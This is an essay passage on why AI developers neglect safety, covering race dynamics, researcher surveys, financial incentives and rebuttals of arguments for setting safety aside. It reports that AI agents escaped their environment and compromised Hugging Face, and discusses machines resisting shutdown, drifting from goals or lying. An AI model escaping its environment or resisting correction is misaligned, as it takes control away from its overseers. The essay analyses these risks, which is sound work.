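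The answer can be different if the rival might wait, so much depends on what each company believes about the other. Suppose both could delay until the chance of disaster had fallen to 5%, after which each would be equally likely to win. Waiting together would then give each an average of 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. If launching today had a 90% chance of causing a disaster, jumping ahead would give a company only 0.1, so both would prefer to wait. At 30%, jumping ahead would give it 0.7, slightly more than waiting, so they would need an enforceable agreement.

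People at the leading companies say they are under this pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement by 1,171 employees of companies that build the most advanced AI, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines. They write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured slower development at the 2026 World Economic Forum, but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. The US Treasury uses the same reasoning. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes its response: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause".

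This testimony is direct and fits the model well, but it is also convenient for the people giving it, since it shifts the blame to their rivals. Better evidence would come from what companies do when the pressure changes. If a company with a long lead took no more care than one with a rival close behind, competition would not explain its conduct well. A company that stopped work while its rivals continued would also show that the pressure has limits. In a partial example, Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its development of advanced models after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

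Competition can't explain all neglect. Samuel was not competing to build superintelligence when he dismissed Wiener's warning. Many of the 72 AGI projects counted in 2020 were too small to be serious competitors. Academic projects, which have less commercial pressure, were not clearly more careful than corporate ones. Competition is a much better explanation for why large companies that acknowledge the danger still do too little about it.

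### Why scientists may avoid the subject

Scientists build their reputations on results that are new, difficult and correct. A paper about a machine that nobody has built is hard to judge by these standards because there is nothing to measure and no way to check the answer. A researcher may therefore think a danger is serious but see no respectable way to work on it.

AI researchers have another reason to be careful about predictions. Earlier researchers made grand promises about thinking machines, and when the machines failed to appear, the field went through "AI winters", periods when it had a bad reputation for overpromising. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic, says that researchers responded by emphasising rigorous results over predictions. Academics are still somewhat more cautious than others about discussing the future.

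Some written answers in Field's survey show the same attitude. After reading a passage about AI risk, one respondent complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another said it reminded them of Kurzweil's books, which they criticized for assuming that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would be as intelligent as a person. Field also cites Vael Gates, who interviewed about 100 AI researchers and found that they preferred technical material by people in their own field to anything philosophical.

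Grace and colleagues gave researchers a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may follow people's instructions to the letter and still not give them what they want, and asked what they thought of the problem. In 2023, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. They may recognise the danger but not yet see it as good research material, or they may think it is too early to make progress, which is one of the advocates' own arguments.

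If professional culture is to blame for the neglect, we should expect researchers to study the danger once they can run experiments on it. Now that anyone can test a powerful language model, the share of papers on safety at the leading machine learning conferences has grown steeply. However, safety funding also grew during these years and may explain part of the increase.

A dislike of speculation should apply equally to hopes and fears. Refusing to predict either follows a professional norm, but a researcher who predicts that AGI will cure diseases and calls its dangers too speculative to discuss must have some other reason for not discussing them. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* observes that AI can already do so much that people hardly need to speculate, so the norm is also a weaker excuse than it used to be. Some researchers, when asked, say that AI will soon surpass people in every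 cognitive task, but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". Reluctance to speculate doesn't explain this, because they have already made an alarming prediction.

### Money and convenient beliefs

An employee with a high salary and valuable shares in an AI company has a financial reason to want the company to carry on. This could lead them to keep quiet about a danger they privately think is serious, or to sincerely come to believe that the danger is small because that belief is more comfortable. The second is motivated reasoning, which is harder to detect because the person isn't lying.

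The evidence that most directly suggests concealment comes from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. But Coxon is one witness, had just accused both companies of behaving irresponsibly, and did not say in this passage that money was the reason. People also soften their language because they don't want to cause panic or sound foolish.

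Coxon's account is evidence against motivated reasoning in the people it describes. If they are afraid in private, money hasn't led them to believe that the danger is small. They may stay for the money, but they may also stay because of competition, loyalty to colleagues or a belief that they can make the company safer.

There is also indirect evidence that people's views fit their employers' interests. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey in which 25% of people working in the AI industry, compared with 20% of the UK public, would let companies train AI on any publicly available data. Academics who study AI agreed with the public, and were even more likely to want companies to get explicit permission from the original creators. We would expect this pattern if pay influenced opinions, but the question was about data rather than catastrophe, the gap was small, and people who already favour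 free use of data may be more willing to work in industry.

Field's results are mixed. People in industry were slightly more likely than academics to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, which would be a convenient belief. But they disagreed more strongly than academics with the statement that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, averaging 1.86 compared with 2.29. Someone looking for an excuse to cut safety research would probably agree with that statement.

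Beyond this, the case is mostly inference. Money influences judgment in many professions, and AI companies offer a great deal of it, so it would be surprising if it had no effect. But we could make a similar inference about safety researchers, whose funders pay them because the danger seems serious, and neither inference shows whether anyone's estimate of the risk is wrong.

Researchers could test this better by asking AI graduates for their risk estimates before they choose a job and again two years later. If estimates fell among those who joined companies but not among similar people who stayed at universities, working for a company would be the likely cause, though the influence might come from colleagues rather than money. If the two groups' estimates differed from the start, that would suggest selection. If they never differed, money would probably not explain what employees believe,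 although it might still affect what they are willing to say.

### Do researchers know the arguments?

Some builders may neglect the danger because they have never studied it. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in AI, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. About two-thirds were academics. Field asked how well they knew several ideas from safety research, then what they thought about AI.

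One of these ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different aims to pursue the same intermediate goals. For example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to cure cancer both have a reason to avoid being switched off. Only 21% knew the idea at least fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. The share who had at most heard of the idea was 58% for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for the alignment problem itself.

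These numbers are less alarming than they sound. By the same measure, 41% were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning textbooks. Experts often don't know terms from outside their own area, and someone may understand that a machine could resist being switched off without knowing what safety researchers call this. Just over half of Field's respondents agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control.

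Respondents who knew the terms tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Those who knew about instrumental convergence were also less inclined to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for only about 5% of the variation.

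Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the arguments. But the survey can't show this, because people who start to worry about AI will probably read about it and learn the terms, while people who think the subject is silly won't bother. Something else could also cause both the knowledge and the worry. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and they were both well informed and worried.

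A small group like this can create the whole pattern. For example, a survey might have 100 respondents, of whom 10 are safety researchers. All 10 know a certain term, and none thinks the risk is overstated. Of the other 90, 20 know the term and 70 don't, and half of the 20 and half of the 70 think the risk is overstated. Overall, 10 of the 30 people who know the term think the risk is overstated (33%), compared with 35 of the 70 who don't (50%). Knowing the term seems to make people worry more, although it makes no difference among the safety researchers or among the other respondents.

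In a small experiment, Field tested whether knowledge causes worry by randomly assigning each participant one of four short passages to read: an argument by Russell, Joy's warning about new technologies, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Worry increased slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the passages had an effect.

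This experiment doesn't rule out an effect either. Only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 for each passage, and they spent less than five minutes reading. Few people change their minds about the future of humanity that quickly. A stronger test would be to offer a course on AI safety to several hundred randomly chosen researchers, then compare their opinions and work a year later with those of researchers who weren't offered it. If the course changed neither their opinions nor their work, ignorance would be a poor explanation of neglect.

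The survey by Grace and colleagues is much larger and gives a better idea of what AI researchers generally believe. They published it in October 2025, but collected the answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people, 15% of those they contacted. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, they paid participants and revealed little about the topic beforehand. They found that most groups responded at similar rates, and that only about 10% of participants had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI.

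The average estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 9%, higher than the median of 5%, because some participants gave very high numbers. 38% of participants put the chance at 10% or more. When asked specifically about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, between 41% and 51% gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the wording. Still, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. These answers strongly suggest that most AI researchers see at least some danger.

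Most respondents (70%) also said society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did then, up from 49% in 2016. In Field's smaller sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. So the average researcher knows about the danger and doesn't oppose safety work, but may still regard it as somebody else's job.

Grace and colleagues also found that participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher odds of an extremely bad outcome. This resembles Field's result and is open to the same objection, since worried people have more reason to think about the risk. It also doesn't show that the people who have thought most about the risk are right. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent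 record of predicting other events) gave 0.38%.

Many AI researchers think the worriers are the uninformed ones. In a 2023 survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. They may be partly right, since someone can know a lot about instrumental convergence and very little about how engineers train a network. In Field's survey, safety researchers knew slightly less about machine learning than other respondents did.

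Opinions may have changed a lot since 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) asked for newer figures, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said the same of faster progress. The questions differed, so some of the apparent change may come from the wording.

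## Are there good reasons to set safety aside?

Explaining why builders neglect a danger doesn't show that they are wrong to neglect it. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company may still have a good argument for ignoring the critics. Advocates have offered six main arguments, some of which conflict. Some advocates think dangerous machines are remote or impossible, others think they are unavoidable, and a few think it would not be bad if machines replaced humanity.

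### It is too early to worry

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, made this case in *MIT Technology Review* in 2016. He had asked fellows of the AAAI when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% answered "never". If they were right, anyone trying to control superintelligence was guessing about a machine nobody knew how to build, while existing AI was causing problems that people could study.

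Some AI developers drew the same conclusion from their daily work. In *Is AI scary?*, Dechter (2013) wrote that he was "not remotely worried" and mentioned the many months he had spent toiling on an AI algorithm. Watching programs fail every day is evidence that success isn't close, but it is weak evidence about the next twenty years, and the AAAI panel of 2009 had already relied on it too heavily.

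In 2020 Etzioni greatly improved the argument for postponement by naming signs that others could check to see whether it was time to worry. They included AI that formulates its own learning problems, self-driving cars and AI doctors. As of December 2026, driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, and AI does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it. Anyone who accepted Etzioni's test in 2020 should therefore be worried by now, or at least be preparing to worry.

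Other sceptics thought different problems deserved the attention. The AI researcher Drew McDermott named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his earlier paper about the intelligence explosion, Chalmers answered that a topic can matter even if another matters more. He wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. That would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

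The 1% estimate is within the range Nielsen considers reasonable. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, he divides the prediction into three steps: people build human-level AI, the AI rapidly makes itself far more intelligent, and this transforms the world. He thinks a reasonable person could give each of the first two steps a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and the last between 0.2 and 0.9, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these gives anything from 0.2% to 73%, so a sceptic at the bottom of every range could have turned down Chalmers's hundred people. But if we set the probability of human-level AI at 1, as the looser definitions now suggest, the lowest reasonable estimate rises to 2%.

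McDermott also doubted that machines could keep improving themselves. If each generation gains half as much intelligence as the one before, the gains add up to no more than twice the first. Chalmers replied that he had defined the generations so that each gains at least a fixed amount. His definition avoids the arithmetic problem, but McDermott can still doubt that every generation could build a successor that much more intelligent. AI progress hasn't settled this yet. However, the danger doesn't depend on unlimited growth, because even a machine slightly cleverer than its makers could be very hard to control if it ran as 100,000 copies.

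The logician Selmer Bringsjord tried to show that superintelligence is impossible. Ordinary computers can compute only what a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute. Bringsjord held that human minds do more than this, and that no machine can create another of a more powerful class. Chalmers answered that intelligence doesn't depend on the class, since a mouse and Einstein may both belong to the same one, and so could minds far more intelligent than Einstein's. If nature contains processes that no computer can reproduce, engineers could try to build those processes into a machine. Bringsjord may be right about human minds, but a machine's danger depends on its abilities, and ordinary computers now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians.

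Progress in AI has most clearly undermined a premise of Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, who thought that nobody could design a greater-than-human intelligence without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replied that machine learning might take a different route, and it did. The builders of language models admit that they don't understand why they succeeded.

The argument that it is too early to worry about safety was respectable in 2016, but it depended on human-level AI being decades away, which nobody can safely assume today. Anyone who still thinks the risk is negligible needs a reason to expect powerful machines to be harmless.

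### A clever enough machine would be good

Eliezer Yudkowsky once thought he had a good reason to set safety aside. In the late 1990s he wanted to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible. He explained why in a series of autobiographical essays in 2008, after he had changed his mind. He had seen no reason to wait, whether or not there is an objective right and wrong. If there is, he had reasoned, a mind far cleverer than ours would discover it and act on it. If there isn't, nothing really matters, so the machine could do no real harm.

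Both halves of this argument are weak. A machine might work out what is right and not care, just as a fraudster may understand why fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. And even if there is no objective morality, people still want to live and can still lose their lives.

Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages. Around 2000 he began to plan for the possibility that there was no objective morality for a machine to find, and this led him to doubt the rest of his view. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he still hoped to build a self-improving machine, but wanted to give it a goal system that could correct its programmers' mistakes, including philosophical ones. He also proposed a "controlled ascent", in which the programmers ask the AI to delay its rapid self-improvement while they catch up. This safeguard works only if the AI is willing to wait, and an AI like that is the least likely to need it.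 Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* records his later, more extreme view that people who publish work on AGI bring the world closer to its end.

The idea that replaced his early belief is now called the orthogonality thesis. In Bostrom's version, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a chess program gives each position a score and searches for moves that lead to high scores. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the score, the same search will be just as good at finding the moves that lose fastest.

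David Hume held that we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but not what to want. Immanuel Kant held that reason requires every rational being to be moral. *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*, a summary of Chalmers's earlier paper, notes that most proposals for controlling an AI's values assume that Hume was right. If Kant was right, people would have less control over a superintelligence's values, but would also have less need for it.

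Ben Goertzel accepts that the thesis may be true in principle but thinks this hardly matters. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012), a debate with Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute, he proposed a rival "Interdependency Thesis", according to which intelligence and goals are closely connected in practice. He called covering the universe with tiny Mickey Mouses a stupid goal, and thought that a highly intelligent system that interacted with the world and could revise its goals would be very unlikely to end up with it. He said the same of a superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi. One reader objected that some highly intelligent people happily spend their lives working on pi.

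Muehlhauser asked why such a machine would ever give up its goal. It has to judge any change to its goal by the goal it has now. A machine whose goal is to make Mickey Mouses can foresee that it would make fewer of them if it gave up that goal, so it has a reason to keep it.

In an abstract that Haggstrom (2020) posted on his blog, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström describe an exception, which is that an AGI might deliberately change its own goals to become better at bargaining. If two machines would both profit from a deal but don't trust each other, one might be able to visibly rewrite itself to value keeping promises, which would give the other a reason to agree. Under strong competition, AGIs might end up with nearly the same goals. This counts against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, since a more intelligent machine would choose its changes differently. But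 goals that help a machine bargain, make threats and resist blackmail needn't make it kind, and the three conclude that their analysis doesn't weaken the arguments about risk.

Mark Waser argues more hopefully that intelligence brings cooperation, so friendly AI is essentially inevitable. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, report that he draws on evolution, human history and the economic benefits of cooperating. But cooperation is worthwhile when each side has something the other needs. People cooperate much more with their trading partners than with chickens, and a superintelligence might need very little from us.

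Goertzel is right that a possible outcome isn't necessarily a likely one. Trained AI systems also get their abilities and aims from the same process, so the two may well be connected. But to justify setting safety aside, a builder would have to show that greater intelligence makes machines care about people, and none of these critics has shown that.

### Safety can only be learned by building

Goertzel's main argument doesn't depend on machines becoming good by themselves. In 2008 the Singularity Institute helped fund his AGI project, OpenCog, and he took the title of director of research at the institute. By 2010 people influenced by the institute were telling him that if OpenCog worked, it would kill everybody. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel replied in an essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and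 Why I Don't Buy It)", which also appears on IEET's website.

The Scary Idea is that building advanced AGI without a proof of its safety, or something close to one, will very probably end the human race. Goertzel couldn't find a clear written argument for this, so he put one together himself. In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are complex and fragile, so even an AGI that started with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it may improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it (a "hard takeoff"). Unless its designers had proved it friendly beforehand, the resulting AGI would probably not respect people's right to exist.

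He thought the claim about random minds was plausible, but told Muehlhauser that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He planned to build a mind with a roughly human-like structure and a friendly-looking set of goals, and then to raise it with care. He considered human values fairly robust, because they have changed many times and already take many forms. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but expected gradual progress first, up to a system that was obviously as intelligent as a very clever person.

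Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a real machine depends on assumptions about physics, which scientists sometimes revise, and on an exact definition of friendliness, which nobody has. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, agree that human values are complex and hard to specify, but they recommend that researchers develop theories of ideal preference, roughly what people would want if they were better informed.

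Goertzel preferred to experiment. Researchers would build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AGI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world and keep dangerous technologies under control.

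Goertzel and Joel Pitt made nine more detailed proposals. They suggest that developers teach an AGI ethics in stages, give it stable goals, and keep the early steps of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. They also suggest creating a community of AGIs that can correct any member that starts to behave badly, but admit that this wouldn't help if one member suddenly became far more powerful than the rest.

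Their last proposal was to develop AGI sooner rather than later. They reasoned that computers and programming tools keep improving, so the same ideas will produce faster progress in ten years than they do today. Developers who start early will move slowly enough for ethics to keep up. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, supports part of this. More hardware probably means a faster intelligence explosion and less time to respond. It also gives a better chance to small projects, which are less likely to be careful.

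This argument was reasonable in 2012, when Goertzel and Pitt could write that practical work on AGI was in no danger of getting ahead of the ethics. Today's developers already have enormous amounts of computing power, so they can no longer slow the process down by starting early, and hurrying now would leave less time for work on ethics.

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Muehlhauser conceded that many people at the institute believed the Scary Idea but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. Goertzel said he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity. He had a strong intuition that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but admitted he could only argue that this was plausible.

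Goertzel also observed that people need much less evidence to try something than to stop others from trying it. That is a good rule for most inventions, since a failure usually harms few people and others can learn from it. But it shouldn't apply to a project that might kill everyone, because the people at risk had no say in it and nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

Goertzel's argument is partly right, because researchers have learned things from real language models that nobody could have worked out in 2010. But the argument succeeds only if the lessons from weak systems also apply to systems strong enough to resist correction. The makers of a robot toddler that lies can learn from it and try again, but they may not get another chance with a superintelligence that lies. Humanity also has no way to make the collective decision at the end of Goertzel's plan. In 2026 more than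 a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked for help in developing a way to slow down, which suggests that they don't have one.

Goertzel was arguing for a kind of safety research. His plan was both to build AGI and to study its ethics, so a project that does only the first is not following his plan in full.

### Friendly AI is impossible, so people should become software

In 2012, Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who hopes to move human minds into computers, argued that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent AI friendly, and that it is unrealistic to expect the whole world to cooperate on making one. He also thought the idea was self-contradictory, because people want AI that learns and adapts, and such a machine couldn't also have a friendly goal that never changes. He concluded that people should keep up with AI by becoming software themselves.

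Arthur Samuel's checkers program is a good counterexample to Koene's claim of contradiction, because it learned a great deal without acquiring a new goal. It adjusted its weights for features such as mobility until it could beat Samuel, but the rules for winning at checkers stayed the same.

The same is true of more general machines. Suppose a machine chooses the action *a* for which Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*) is highest, where *P* is the probability it gives to each outcome *o* if it takes that action, and *U* is how much it values that outcome. When the machine learns, it changes *P*, but it doesn't have to change *U*, and it has the reason Muehlhauser gave for leaving *U* alone.

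Koene's claim is more convincing as a practical warning. Engineers can't point to the part of a trained neural network that holds its goal, because the same numbers produce both its abilities and its goals. When they train it to do something new, they may change its goal without noticing. Goertzel similarly argues that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing power, so real systems will partly run on unconscious processes and may drift away from their original goals. His GOLEM design might keep its goals while it improves itself, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical. So a machine that learns can keep a fixed goal in principle, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a trained one will.

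Even if Koene were right, becoming software wouldn't solve the problem. In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene wants to use emulation to experiment on human minds and eventually modify their "reward functions", which determine what people find worth pursuing. If a learning machine can't stay friendly, neither can an emulated person who keeps rewriting their own mind to compete with learning machines.

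Koene would reply that people don't need guarantees if they have a balance of power. Human beings aren't perfectly friendly either, but most are about equally intelligent, and they keep one another in check. This is his best point, but it depends on nobody becoming much more powerful than everyone else. An emulation that could copy itself a million times could upset the balance much more easily than any living person can.

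Koene's argument also contains a tension. He worries that a mind that can revise its own drives may notice that the universe has no built-in purpose and lose the will to do anything. He infers that truly general superintelligent AI may be impossible. If it is, people have much less reason to hurry to upload their minds to compete with it.

Hugo de Garis, who used to build artificial brains, thinks friendly AI is impossible for a different reason. Goertzel and Pitt report his view that a mind vastly superior to ours would almost certainly not care about us, just as people exploit less intelligent animals. If he is right, the obvious conclusion is that nobody should build one. To recommend competing instead, Koene also has to assume that nobody can prevent others from building it. Goertzel and Pitt make the same assumption, because countries that ignored a ban would gain an advantage and would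 be hard to catch. That is a serious argument against relying on a ban, but it gives no reason to skip safety work on the machines people do build.

### Delay costs lives

Many people die every day of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. In his 2010 essay, Goertzel summed up his view of those who would hold back AGI because of speculative fears: "then you're killing my grandma". He was joking, but he made the serious point that delay also leads to deaths, even if nobody can say which people AGI would have saved.

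We can estimate the trade-off starting from assumptions that strongly favour Goertzel. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, 60 million die each year, and AGI would end all death immediately if it succeeded but kill everyone if it failed. If building it today has a 10% chance of failure, the expected toll is 800 million deaths.

If people wait ten years, 600 million of them will die in the meantime, and the other 7.4 billion will face whatever risk remains. If the risk today is 10%, waiting therefore saves lives only if the risk falls below about 2.7%. If the risk today is *p* and people wait *t* years, it has to fall below (8,000*p* − 60*t*) / (8,000 − 60*t*), where 8,000 is the current population and 60 is the number of deaths per year, both in millions.

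| Risk if people build AGI today | Risk must fall below this after 1 year | Risk must fall below this after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% | Waiting always costs lives |
| 10% | 9.3% | 2.7% |
| 25% | 24.4% | 18.9% |

Waiting is easier to justify when the risk is higher. Someone who puts the risk at 25% should accept a year's delay even if it lowers the risk by less than one percentage point. If the risk is below 0.75%, a year's delay would lose more lives than it could save. Much of the disagreement about delay is therefore about the size of the risk.

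The assumptions about curing death also matter. Even a friendly AGI would need time to test its medicines, and it couldn't prevent every death. If it prevented only one in three, a year's delay would cause 20 million additional deaths instead of 60 million, and lowering the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point would offset them.

Counting future generations makes a much bigger difference, because extinction would also prevent them from ever living. If 100 billion more people would otherwise be born, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Bostrom used far larger numbers in 2003, because people might one day settle other star systems. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Goertzel could fairly answer that he owes more to his grandmother than to people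 who may never exist. Philosophers have argued about this for decades without settling it.

Waiting is also useless unless somebody uses the time to make AGI safer. In this example, a ten-year delay without any safety work would lead to 600 million deaths for no benefit. A delay would leave humanity without an AGI's help against other threats, such as engineered viruses, and Goertzel considers this another reason to go ahead.

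The harm caused by delay is therefore a strong argument against a long pause if the risk is small or the time would be wasted, but a poor one against safety research. Most safety research doesn't delay anything, because a company can hire a hundred safety researchers and keep building at the same time.

### Human survival is not the highest aim

The arguments so far assume that human extinction would be a disaster. A few advocates disagree, or think that something else matters more. De Garis expects a war over whether to build godlike artificial intellects, which he calls "artilects". In his account, the Cosmists want to build them and spread intelligence through the universe, while the Terrans oppose this because they fear that such machines would eliminate or marginalise humanity. In a recent interview summarised by the Lifeboat Foundation, he suggests that artilects could be trillions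 of trillions of times more capable than people. He remains torn between the two sides.

A Cosmist can argue that humans matter because they can think, feel and create, so a mind that does all of this far better should matter more. On this view, it would be selfish to prevent such a mind from existing just to protect one species, and we would hardly admire apes that had prevented humans from evolving.

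This reasoning assumes that the machines would have experiences worth having. If they were highly intelligent but unconscious, they could fill the galaxy with factories and there would be nobody to enjoy any of it. Cosmists who care about the outcome should therefore be very concerned about what kind of machine people build. A universe full of worthless objects, such as tiny Mickey Mouse figures, should appal them as much as anyone.

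It also doesn't follow that builders may sacrifice people already alive. Most of us think it would be good if a happy couple had a child, but not if they had to kill their neighbours to make room. De Garis's Cosmists would be imposing their choice on eight billion people, very few of whom agree with it.

Goertzel also calls himself a cosmist, but his version leaves people a choice. He would like to become a "transhuman superbeing" and wants everyone else to have the same opportunity, but he wrote in his 2010 essay that he wouldn't want anyone to be forced into it, and that ordinary humanity should continue if some people prefer it. This avoids the main objection to de Garis's Cosmists, but it makes safety more important, because the people who decline can survive only if the superbeings, or the AGIs that helped to create them, leave them alone.

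Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and won the Turing Award for it, argues that people should prepare for AI to succeed us and not fear it. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to expect AI to succeed us: humanity has no single government or shared view that could coordinate a different outcome; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at human level; and over time, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. He concluded that AIs, or people enhanced by AI, will inevitably take over.

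These reasons are plausible, though the last is more doubtful because the most intelligent people don't usually run the world. But even if all four are true, they only support the prediction that AI will replace people. That isn't a reason to set safety aside, just as the inevitability of death isn't a reason to stop taking medicine. Sutton also claims that people should welcome AI as a kind of offspring, but whether they should depends on what the AI is like. Parents still care how their children turn out, even though the children will one day replace them.

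How much power people should give up to AI became a public dispute in November 2026. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

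Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that an AI that governs society is very different from one that does a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Both accounts can be true, since some of a company's staff can hold a view that its chief executive rejects. The employees Axios described also need not have shared the Cosmists' willingness to let humanity end. Someone might want AI to make certain decisions because they expect it to decide better and save more lives.

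Amodei's distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle every case. An AI is completing a task when it allocates hospital beds, sets interest rates or directs an air force. If people hand over enough tasks like these, they may give up governing without deciding to. For each decision, it would help to ask whether people can understand what the AI is doing and take the decision back before it is too late. Wiener raised the same difficulty in 1960.

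### Disagreement or neglect?

Someone who has examined the danger and rejected it for stated reasons isn't neglecting it, even if the reasons turn out to be wrong. By this standard, Bringsjord, McDermott, Goertzel and Koene should all be called mistaken rather than careless. Not every sceptic does as well. Chalmers set out his argument in numbered steps so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was false. He found that only three of the seven commentators who wholeheartedly rejected the conclusion engaged with the steps in detail. The other four raised matters such as embodiment and culture, but didn't explain why engineers couldn't give a machine those too.

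The critics haven't always met this standard either. Muehlhauser admitted that nobody had clearly written down their argument, so they couldn't fairly accuse Goertzel in 2012 of neglecting it. Supporters have since written it down many times, so a developer who relies on Goertzel's essay today also has to answer the newer arguments.

People who give a reason for setting safety aside should act as if they believe it. Someone who thinks it is too early to work on safety should say what would change their mind, as Etzioni did, and start work when that happens. Someone who thinks that safety can only be learned by building should study how each system behaves before building a stronger one. Someone who objects that people will die because of delay can still do all the safety work that causes no delay. Even someone who would welcome AI successors has good reason to make sure that the successors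 are conscious and that the people they replace have agreed. A developer who gives one of these reasons but does none of the work that follows from it is neglecting safety, even if the reason is good.

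## Why do others put safety at the centre?

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, argues that AI researchers should treat safety the way civil engineers treat keeping bridges up, as part of the job rather than a separate field. On this view, if a machine harms the people it was meant to help, its builders have failed at AI itself and can't leave the problem to ethicists. Yet Russell observes in *If We Succeed* (2022) that AI papers seldom consider what will happen if the research succeeds.

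Russell and others put safety at the centre because they think people need to learn how to give machines safe goals before building very capable ones. They argue that a capable machine pursues the goal it has, and that power and resources help with most goals. They also argue that people can't reliably foresee mistakes in a goal, or correct them once the machine is powerful.

### From a chess robot to a research agenda

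The argument starts from what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine is intelligent if it acts in ways likely to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective, such as minimising travel time for a route planner or winning for a game-playing program, and the machine works out how to achieve it. A more capable machine is better at achieving its objective, but greater intelligence needn't improve the objective itself.

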